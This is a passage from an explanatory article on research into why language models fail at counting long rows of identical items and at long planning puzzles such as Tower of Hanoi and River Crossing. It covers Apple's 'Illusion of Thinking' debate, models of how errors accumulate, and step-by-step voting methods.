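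Dai and Fan made a broader comparison using object tracking. They gave models four objects and a history of swaps, much like the four-letter task described earlier. Turning reasoning on increased the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could track, with a median increase of 4.6 times, but it raised their counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07. In the tracking task, a model can easily write down the order of the four objects after each swap, and the list shows which swap comes next.

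Counting also improves when the items differ. In the test by Shan and colleagues, each record had its own content, so a model could list the records one by one. Turning reasoning on, or switching to a reasoning version, raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in each of 12 comparisons. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 30 percent for ten records and zero for twenty, while the reasoning versions stayed accurate over a much wider range. Twenty records are far fewer than the rows on which Dai and Fan's models failed, so the two experiments differ in size as well as in whether the items have names.

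### Copying and failed reasoning

If models lose their place among identical items, they should also have trouble copying them. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the row exactly into a message for another program, a task that involved no counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items without error and then began to leave out blocks of 50 to 200. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 items and then began to add extra ones. Losing one's place would produce both kinds of error.

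The lengths that the models can copy fit the explanation less well. Gemini's copying limit is close to its counting capacity of 352, but Claude Sonnet 5 can copy 448 items and count only 89. If it can reproduce 400 a's exactly, it should be able to number each one as it writes and read off the last number. Between 89 and 448 items, it may fail to count more because of how it goes about the task than because it lacks names. Dai and Fan suggest that copying is easier because each new item lets the model find its place again. Writing a number after each item might interfere with this, but they did not test it.

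They also did not test a prompt that tells the model to number the items. They report that no prompt they tried raised counting capacity, but they tried only turning reasoning on and adding long stretches of neutral text before the question. Their result therefore does not rule out the elicitation thesis.

The models' own reasoning suggests that numbering would often go wrong. Dai and Fan sorted 697 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer or none:

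| What happened in the reasoning | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The model counted its own copy of the row, which differed from the original, ran past the end or stopped at a round number | 247 |
| The model kept recounting until it ran out of tokens, or its answer never reached the reply | 195 |
| The model counted but made a slip, such as misjudging the size of the last group | 151 |
| The model named an answer before counting, or described counting without doing any | 104 |

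The largest group fits the explanation best. One model numbered items up to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the row it was given. It could produce the next number each time but had no signal for when to stop. The errors in the last group of items may have the same cause, since a model that has lost track of its position cannot determine how many items remain.

Other cases look more like the unused steps discussed earlier. In 434 of the 697, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some correct answers also had no visible basis. One model stopped counting at 93 and then answered 198, which was correct. An AI system helped sort the cases based on the visible text. Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the sorting may miss part of what the model did.

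### Splitting a long list

If the missing names are the problem, adding names to the input should make written steps useful again. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*. They used lists of one repeated word, such as "apple", and in half the conditions divided the list into parts with vertical bars. The model either gave only the total or wrote out steps. With a divided list, the steps were a count for each part, under labels such as "part1" and "part2", and then the sum.

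The table gives the percentage of exact answers.

| Model and number of items | Undivided, total only | Undivided, with steps | Divided, total only | Divided, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 11 to 20 | 38 | 45 | 20 | 95 |
| Llama 3 8B, 11 to 20 | 80 | 29 | 8 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 41 to 50 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, 91 to 100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91 to 100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |

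For most of the models, writing out steps without dividing the list helped little or lowered accuracy, and so did dividing the list without writing out steps. Only doing both helped consistently. The explanation predicts this, because a step such as "part 3: 17" ties a count to a specific part of the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as either change alone greatly raised its accuracy. It may have been able to reason without showing it before giving its total.

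Hasani and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5-7B arrives at the total. They copied the activations at a given item into an otherwise blank counting prompt and looked at which number the model then produced. The number grew from item to item and restarted after each bar. The network has several small counts and no total, which helps explain why bars without steps are of little use. In 43.6 percent of Llama 3 8B's errors on lists of 11 to 30 items, the wrong total was the size of the largest part.

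They used activation patching to check that the total depends on the part counts. In one example, the first list has parts of 7, 4 and 8 items and the second has parts of 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the activations linked to the second part of each list changed the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12, as if the 4 and the 6 had been swapped. The model was therefore adding up the part counts from its written steps.

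Most of the remaining errors came from counting the items within each part. GPT-4o always added its part counts correctly, and the weakest of the five models did so 86 percent of the time. The researchers gave the smaller models parts of 6 to 9 items and gave GPT-4o and Gemini parts of 15 to 25, because the models could usually count that many directly. The short parts and the labels that tie each count to its place may together explain much of the gain. The experiment does not separate their effects, because every division into parts included both.

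Dividing a task into parts is a form of elicitation, and the bars do not reveal the total. But the researchers placed the bars, so the model did not have to keep track of its own place among the identical items. To place the bars itself, the model would have to copy the list with the bars added, and any item it dropped or repeated would make the total wrong.

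## Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing: what the collapse showed

A planning puzzle requires a whole list of moves, rather than the single number that answers a counting task, and one illegal move makes the answer wrong. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models could solve small versions of several such puzzles but failed every time beyond a certain size. Critics replied that the test itself had caused many of the failures.

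The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the upper n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

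M(n) = 2·M(n − 1) + 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 1 move for one disk, 7 for three, 31 for five, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

The Tower of Hanoi solution quickly gets long as disks are added, but no single move takes much thought. In the shortest solution, every second move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs. The move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk. The task is complex because it has many moves that depend on earlier ones and the player must keep track of every disk's position.

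### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, suspected that some mathematics benchmarks had leaked into training data. They wanted tasks whose difficulty they could raise in small steps, and chose four puzzles:

- *Tower of Hanoi*, with the rules above.
- *Checker Jumping*, in which n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
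- *River Crossing*, in which n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, and the boat cannot cross empty.
- *Blocks World*, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A program carried out the moves and accepted any legal solution, even if not the shortest.

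On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, as one would expect if the ordinary models failed because they wrote too few steps. On the largest puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

Solution length did not predict which puzzle a model would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few worked examples of them.

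Two further findings made the paper famous. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more thinking tokens until about the size at which they began to fail, then wrote fewer, although most were still far below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude. The researchers also put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, expecting this to make the task much easier, but the models failed at about the same sizes. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a solution.

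### River Crossing puzzles without a solution

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Alex Lawsen later told readers that the paper was a joke and full of errors. Its objection to the River Crossing test is still correct.

A River Crossing puzzle can be solved with up to three pairs if the boat holds two people, up to five if it holds three, and any number if it holds four or more. Apple used a boat for three in all puzzles with more than three pairs. Every puzzle with six or more pairs was therefore impossible, and the models scored zero on it whatever they answered.

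Shojaee and colleagues cut these puzzles from their revised paper, explaining that six or more pairs need a boat that holds four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They add that the main finding stands because most models had already failed at the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

Lawsen goes further and claims that the models lost points for correctly recognising impossible puzzles. An answer of "impossible" would be weak evidence that a model had recognised this. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini repeatedly called solvable puzzles impossible after long and faulty reasoning. It failed on five pairs with a three-person boat, the largest puzzle that can be solved with that boat.

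Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* with only solvable puzzles. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at each setting, with 2 to 100 pairs and a boat that held two, three or four. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, which takes nearly 200 crossings.

That puzzle is long but easy. Two complete pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so these crossings never break the rule about agents. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, and Gemini did worst with four and especially five pairs in such a boat, where it also used the most tokens. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

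Gemini also had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Apple used for its three-pair puzzle. The early failure that Apple cites in its defence was real, but it seems specific to the models in that study, not typical of reasoning models in general.

### Running out of room

Lawsen also argues that the answers to large Hanoi puzzles do not fit within the token limit. A move in Apple's format takes about ten tokens, so the list of moves alone needs about 2,600 tokens for eight disks, 10,000 for ten, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. With a limit of 64,000, a model could not write out a correct solution for thirteen disks even if it could compute every move. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks.

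The limit does not explain why models fail at eight disks. The first version of Lawsen's comment assumed that a model repeatedly writes out the full list of moves while reasoning, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse began. Readers objected that models do not do this, and the corrected version accepts that most models fail well before the limit. Khan and colleagues also calculate that the answer no longer fits at thirteen disks, but they wrongly say that the models Apple tested failed at that point.

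Lawsen's corrected argument is that models choose to stop early. In an informal replication on Twitter, one model wrote: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A grader that accepts only complete lists of moves would mark this answer wrong, even if every move it listed was correct.

Apple replies that the models made wrong moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks after about 100 of 1,023. A list that only stopped early would contain no wrong moves. Still, a set of answers can include both wrong moves and lists that stop early, and Apple did not report how often each occurred.

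In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks, 30 puzzles at each size, and allowed each model the longest output its provider offers. Other language models then searched the reasoning for claims that the full answer would be too long to write out. The researchers call making such claims "context anxiety", and they counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model abandoned the task with one.

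| Model | Correct, 7 disks (%) | Correct, 8 disks (%) | Correct, 10 disks (%) | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74 | 41 | 8 | 73.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 55 | 16 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 29 | 5 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 | 22 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66 | 34 | 7 | 41.6 |
| o4-mini | 83 | 61 | 22 | 19.7 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, both of which Apple tested, most often stopped before finishing an answer. Lawsen was therefore right that unfinished answers made up a good part of their failures. But the other four models mostly failed while trying to solve the puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly ever stopped early, had the lowest scores of all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early far less often than its predecessor and still solved only 55 percent of the eight-disk puzzles.

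The automatic judges' classification is rough. Compared with the consensus of three human readers, they flagged 21 percent of the cases they should have passed and missed 20 percent of those they should have flagged. The twelve-disk puzzles are also an unfair test of the Claude models, because a full solution exceeds the 64,000-token limit. By the paper's figures, each move takes about 25 Claude tokens in the wording it required, so twelve disks need about 102,000.

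Igbinedion and colleagues believe the models stop because they overestimate how many tokens the answer needs. When the reasoning contained a complaint about length, the model's estimate was about 24 percent too high; otherwise it was about 19 percent too low. But the models made these estimates after answering, so the estimates cannot show what led them to stop.

A better test is whether a model solves more puzzles once it stops breaking off. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on correct reasoning that contained no complaints about length. They trained it on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers. At seven disks, the rate of such complaints fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 percent, which is one more puzzle out of 30. At five disks, accuracy rose from 76.7 to 83.3 percent, or two more puzzles. For this model, at least,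 breaking off was not the main reason it failed to solve the puzzles.

### Programs and tools

A model that cannot list 32,767 moves may still be able to write a program that lists them. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm figures. The Decoder reports that Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the same point about Python. Chan also sees the drop in thinking tokens as good judgement, since writing out thousands of moves by hand is a bad way to solve the puzzle.

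Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so reproducing one is little evidence of reasoning. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and is testing whether the student understands the method.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different abilities. The program is good evidence that the model has the method for Tower of Hanoi in some form, whether understood or memorised. It is no evidence that the model can carry out the method, because asking for a program leaves the execution to the computer.

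Khan and colleagues at Pfizer argue that Apple measured how models perform when they can't use tools. When they let o4-mini write and run Python code, it solved River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three by systematically searching the possible crossings. This is a fair comparison of the same model on the same puzzle with and without tools.

They put more weight on another result, in which o4-mini with Python solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy, and Gemini solved one with 100 pairs without code, yet they present the 20-pair puzzle as far harder than the one o4-mini had failed without tools. o4-mini's first plan was wrong, but it found the mistake by running its own simulation and switched to moving complete pairs. GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, also started with a wrong plan, but it never checked the plan and gave an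 invalid solution. A tool seems to help with strategy only if the model uses it to test the strategy. The evidence is a few published conversations, so it doesn't show how often each model would succeed.

### Random choices and the supplied algorithm

DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues set its temperature to zero, which makes it take the most probable token every time. They were testing whether chance could also have contributed to the collapse, since a model normally picks each token at random in proportion to its probability and will now and then pick a bad one over thousands of tokens. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came slightly earlier at temperature zero, where the model solved no eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2 percent with random sampling.

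This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but an accumulation of small errors is still possible because the most probable token can be wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the Hanoi collapse to such an accumulation.

Including the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt did not change the models' scores, but this is limited evidence. The models may already have been able to write a correct Hanoi program, in which case the prompt gave them no new information. After a critic raised this objection, Shojaee and colleagues ran the same test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and the algorithm did not help there either.

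But the algorithm the researchers supplied for Checker Jumping tries each legal move in turn and backs up whenever it reaches a dead end. A model that followed it would still have to search for the right moves and keep track of every branch it had already tried. The researchers describe this as merely executing prescribed steps, which fits the Hanoi algorithm much better. Their result on Checker Jumping therefore does not separate execution from move selection.

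Apple's answer format lists each move as a disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to, without the resulting position. According to Lawsen, models working on large puzzles tend to go straight to this list and do not write out the positions in their reasoning either. To locate a disk, the model then has to look back for that disk's last move. That is easier than working through a whole list of swaps in one pass, but it leaves more room for error than reading the current position from the line above.

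### Asking for a few moves at a time

In the experiment that bears most directly on elicitation, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Hanoi puzzles with 3 to 10 disks in stages rather than all at once. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the resulting position. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size.

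This kept every answer short, so it should have solved the problem if long answers were the cause. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The average number of tokens per request rose with the number of disks while the model could solve the puzzle, then fell, as in Apple's experiment. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that the model in some way detects that it can't solve the puzzle. The token limit cannot have caused the drop, because the model used fewer tokens on the large puzzles even when the required reply was short.

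Another setup had two copies of the model take turns proposing the next few moves, with a shared record of what had happened so far. This did worse and ran into trouble starting at four disks, a puzzle with a 15-move solution. The two copies seldom broke a rule, but they had difficulty choosing moves that made progress. They moved disks back and forth in loops and kept using large numbers of tokens.

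The comparison does not show how much the stages helped or hurt Gemini, because the researchers compared Gemini's staged results with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, whose scores they read off Apple's charts by eye. Splitting the answer into stages also does not reduce the number of moves. An eight-disk puzzle still takes at least 255 moves, and a mistake in an early stage carries over into all the later ones.

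*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) broke the task up further. Each prompt gave the optimal strategy and the current position, and asked for one move and the resulting position. Every move was a new request, with no record of earlier ones. For most of the models tested, this worked better than asking for the whole solution at once, on both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. It also worked better than letting the model choose how many moves to make before starting afresh, which suggests that separating the moves helps in itself, not only by keeping the text short.

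On Checker Jumping, the method had a different problem. The models got most positions right nearly every time, but long puzzles contained a few positions that they got wrong more often than not. Asking several times and taking the most common answer does not help when the most common answer is wrong. The difficult positions were largely different for each model, so they do not seem to be inherently harder than the rest.

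Pushkin and Abbé got past many of these positions by changing the prompt again. When repeated answers disagreed, they had the model write out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position or the one before it, and tallied what these longer answers proposed for the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 0 to 76 percent with 13 checkers on each side (195 moves), and GPT-5.2's from 0 to 80 percent with 17 on each side (323 moves). GPT-5.2 could often get a difficult position right when it reached it from an earlier one, but not when the prompt started there. The position and the strategy were the same in both cases, so this failure came from how the prompt posed the question.

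### Newer models on the same puzzles

Apple tested models from early 2025. Later models do better, though how much better depends on the puzzle. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73 percent of a set of Hanoi problems of increasing size when working alone, and 91 percent as part of a system of planning agents.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's. On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable as the puzzles got harder, while the other four often failed from the second level of difficulty onward. On Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro coped with harder puzzles than the other models did, but failed at the hardest levels.

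On Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided complete collapse at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model overall, was among those that collapsed. This result calls for caution because Utsho and colleagues use "collapse" for an answer that is incomplete or that their program cannot read, and "fail" for a complete answer that breaks a rule. A model that cut its list of moves short to save space would therefore count as collapsed. They also did not raise the token limit for harder puzzles, and they report difficulty levels instead of numbers of disks, which makes their results hard to compare with Apple's.

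Pushkin and Abbé's results on Checker Jumping are the clearest sign of progress. The models Apple tested had collapsed at four checkers on each side, which takes 24 moves. Companies have since replaced all the models in these tests with stronger ones, so the best models can probably solve larger puzzles now.

### Sorting the failures

The objections do not apply equally to all the puzzles. The table leaves out Blocks World, which played little part in the dispute.

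| Puzzle | Failures due to the test | Failures due to the answer format | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing | All puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three | Probably none, as the solutions are short | Three pairs for Apple's models; four and five pairs with a boat for three for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Tower of Hanoi | None known | All puzzles with 13 or more disks, and some unfinished answers on smaller ones | Wrong moves from about seven or eight disks |
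| Checker Jumping | None known | Probably none at the sizes where Apple's models failed | Whole solutions without help; a few difficult positions even with the strategy supplied |

The River Crossing results lost the most value as evidence. The remaining failures are on puzzles where the rule about agents allows very few workable crossings, and o4-mini solved one of these once it could run a search. This suggests that models have more trouble choosing moves than carrying them out.

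The elicitation thesis explains only some of the Tower of Hanoi failures. Asking for a program shows that the models have the method, and some of them could have written more of the answer than they did. But shorter answers did not get Gemini 2.5 Pro past eight disks, and training a model to complain less about length hardly raised its score. In the remaining failures, the model has a correct procedure and room to write out the result, but still makes a wrong move somewhere in the 255 moves that eight disks require.

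## How small errors add up over many steps

A model can make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves even if each move is easy, because the small chance of error at each one adds up.

### Independent errors

Let e be the step error rate, the chance that a model gets a single step wrong, and let s be the number of steps. If e stays the same throughout and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a solution with no mistakes is

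accuracy = (1 − e)^s

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the puzzles from the Apple study. For Tower of Hanoi with n disks, s is 2ⁿ − 1. The table shows the result for a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong on average (e = 0.001).

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a solution with no mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
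| 5 | 31 | 97 |
| 8 | 255 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2 |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 |

The model is as accurate on each move with twelve disks as with five. Its accuracy on the whole puzzle would still collapse as disks are added, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves it must get right.

Some real scores are close to this pattern. In the test by Igbinedion and colleagues, o4-mini scored 83, 61 and 22 percent with seven, eight and ten disks. A constant error rate of just under 0.15 percent per move would give 83, 69 and 22 percent. Three figures cannot confirm the formula, but these do not require assuming that the model suddenly loses the ability to make moves at a certain number of disks.

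*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to calculate how long a task can get before accuracy drops below one half. The limit is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 percent and 693 steps at 0.1 percent. Raising single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 99 to 99.9 percent, therefore makes the model equally reliable on tasks ten times as long. In Tower of Hanoi, however, halving the error rate lets the model handle only about one more disk.

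Long correct runs are consistent with the formula, though some researchers take them as evidence against it. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carries out MD5, a standard procedure for turning a message into a short code, through a 196-step transcript of dependent tool calls. A model with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step would complete 196 steps without a mistake 82 percent of the time, so a success of that length shows that the error rate can be low.

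The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because a model may recover from a mistake and one mistake may make others more or less likely. For example, if most of a model's mistakes fall in the same few attempts, the remaining attempts succeed more often than the formula predicts.

### Noise that crosses a threshold

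Raju and Netrapalli, in *A model of errors in transformers*, report that the formula for independent errors fits their measurements poorly, and they propose another based on how attention works. At each step of a long addition, the network needs only a few earlier tokens, such as two digits and a carry. But it also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, each of which adds some noise to the result.

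The noise does no harm while it stays below a threshold. The model outputs one token from its vocabulary, and if the result is only slightly off, the correct token is still the closest. Outputting that token removes the noise, as rounding removes a small measurement error. A longer task puts more irrelevant tokens in the text, so the noise is more likely to cross the threshold and produce a wrong token.

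The formula has two parameters, which the researchers fit separately for each model and prompt. The noise rate r describes how much noise each token contributes. The other parameter, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the correct one. If c is the length of the task, for example in digits or moves, then

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version, which together give the probability that the combined noise in q directions stays below the threshold. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to

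accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table gives accuracy in percent for r = 0.0001. The last column shows the accuracy if errors are independent and the step error rate is 0.46 percent, chosen so that both formulas agree at length 100.

| Length of task | Noise with a threshold | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100 | 89 |
| 50 | 98 | 80 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 22 | 40 |
| 400 | 6 | 16 |

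With a threshold, accuracy stays close to 100 percent on short tasks and then drops much faster. A model that almost never fails on short problems can therefore fail on most problems that are only a few times longer, even though it works the same way on both.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts in all. The tasks included reversing a list, adding and multiplying long numbers, and writing out the first moves of a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and the prompt gave a rule for working out each move. According to the fitted values, accuracy on the Hanoi task drops to one half after about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Gemini Flash and 130 for Gemini Pro.

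The researchers conclude that the Hanoi collapse comes from accumulated noise, not a failure of reasoning, since the model did not have to find the method. But their version seems harder than the usual puzzle. In the test by Igbinedion and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 60 percent of ordinary seven-disk puzzles, which take 127 moves. The shuffled labels and the less familiar rule probably made each move harder.

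The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini Pro added two numbers without instructions on how to add them. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switched between methods depending on the length of the numbers, in which case no single noise rate could describe it. When they gave the model a fixed procedure that split the numbers into digits and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted. But the fitted value of q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens.

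The shape of the curve also does not show how the errors build up. The formula above assumes they tend to push in the same direction, so their typical size grows in proportion to length. A version in which they partly cancel out fitted the data equally well overall. The researchers prefer the first version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

Prompts designed to reduce the noise also reduced errors, which supports their account. For multiplication, the new prompt had the model write each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. This labels each digit with its place, which should help attention find the right one. When Gemini Flash multiplied 7,869 by a longer number with the ordinary prompt, its accuracy fell to 50 percent at about 8 digits, according to the fitted values. With the labels, it fell to 50 percent at about 17 digits, compared with 12 for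 the stronger Gemini Pro with the ordinary prompt.

The step-by-step procedure for addition also raised the same limit, from about 19 to 36 digits for DeepSeek-R1 and from about 20 to 27 for Gemini Flash. The error rate per step therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and better elicitation can lower it even when the model was already writing out its steps.

### A million moves without a mistake

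Another approach is to leave the error rate as it is and catch mistakes before they affect the next step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, and gave it no tools.

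In each call, the software asks the model for one move and the resulting position. It repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next call. It discards replies that exceed 750 tokens or break the required format.

Let p be the chance that a single reply is right. In the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with one another, and the chance of completing s moves without a mistake is

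accuracy = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If p is 99 percent, a right reply is 99 times as likely as a wrong one, and if the winner must lead by k votes, the odds that it is right rise to 99^k to 1. With k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 970,000 moves. That is still about one mistake per 20-disk puzzle, so the system finishes only 34 percent of the time. With k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, and the system finishes 99 percent of the time. Without voting, it would have practically no chance of finishing.

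GPT-4.1 mini was wrong only about once in 1,000 replies, so k = 3 was enough. The calculation also assumes that errors in repeated replies to the same prompt are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and no move was wrong both times.

But some moves in the full puzzle were much harder than the rest. One needed 18 votes because the model often treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one. Discarding suspect replies helped with such moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, often because the reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Few replies were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

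Asking for one move at a time also keeps voting affordable. Replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly, and two long lists of moves seldom do. By the researchers' formula, at 99 percent accuracy per move, asking for 100 moves per call would cost 2.7 times as much overall as asking for one, and asking for 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much.

The researchers did much of the work of solving the puzzle before the model made its first move. They decided that a step would be one move and worked out what information each call needed. Their prompt gave the direction in which the smallest disk moves and the complete method described earlier, which alternates between moving that disk and making the only other legal move. Each call also included the previous move and the current position, so the model only had to check which kind of move came next, find it and write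 down the new position.

Meyerson and colleagues say openly that they wanted to test execution separately from finding a strategy, and they note that models often suggest this method themselves. Their result shows that a small model can carry out a very long procedure if software keeps the state and checks each step by voting, but not that the model could organise the work this way itself.

In a preliminary experiment, the model had a larger role in splitting up the task. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into smaller problems and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly and reached 95 percent accuracy on six-digit numbers. People still designed the system that told the copies to split the problem and vote, and the tasks were far shorter than the Hanoi puzzle.

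### When more votes make things worse

Voting can lower accuracy on the few positions in Checker Jumping that a model usually gets wrong. Suppose a model gets such a position right 45 percent of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of picking the right answer to 35 percent, and a lead of ten lowers it to 12 percent.

When Pushkin and Abbé applied the same kind of voting to Checker Jumping, o4-mini solved 76 percent of puzzles with 11 checkers on each side, 16 percent with 12 and none with 13. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8 percent on every move.

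The typical mistake in Checker Jumping was in execution. When o4-mini had to add a red checker to a long block of red checkers, it tended to leave one out when writing the new position, so the board came out too short. GPT-5.2 tended to write one blue checker too many. Models make similar mistakes when they count or copy long rows of identical items. The disks in Tower of Hanoi all have different numbers, which makes a new position easier to write correctly. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares but did not test this.

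An average error rate can hide errors that voting can't fix. If a model makes mistakes on 1 percent of steps at random, voting helps, but if it always fails on the same step in every hundred, no number of votes will help unless the prompt changes too.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The step error rate can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word and had to reply with the running total. The model didn't need to plan, because the researchers supplied the numbers and chose their order.

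With direct answers, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its conversations. At a constant error rate of 1 percent per turn, 86 percent of the conversations would still have been free of mistakes. This comparison is a little unfair because the total starts at zero, so the first turn only requires looking up a number, while later turns also require addition.

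Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This score fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. With a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. The models made more new mistakes as the share of mistakes in the history increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Because a language model learns to continue text in a likely way, a history full of errors may make another error a likely continuation.

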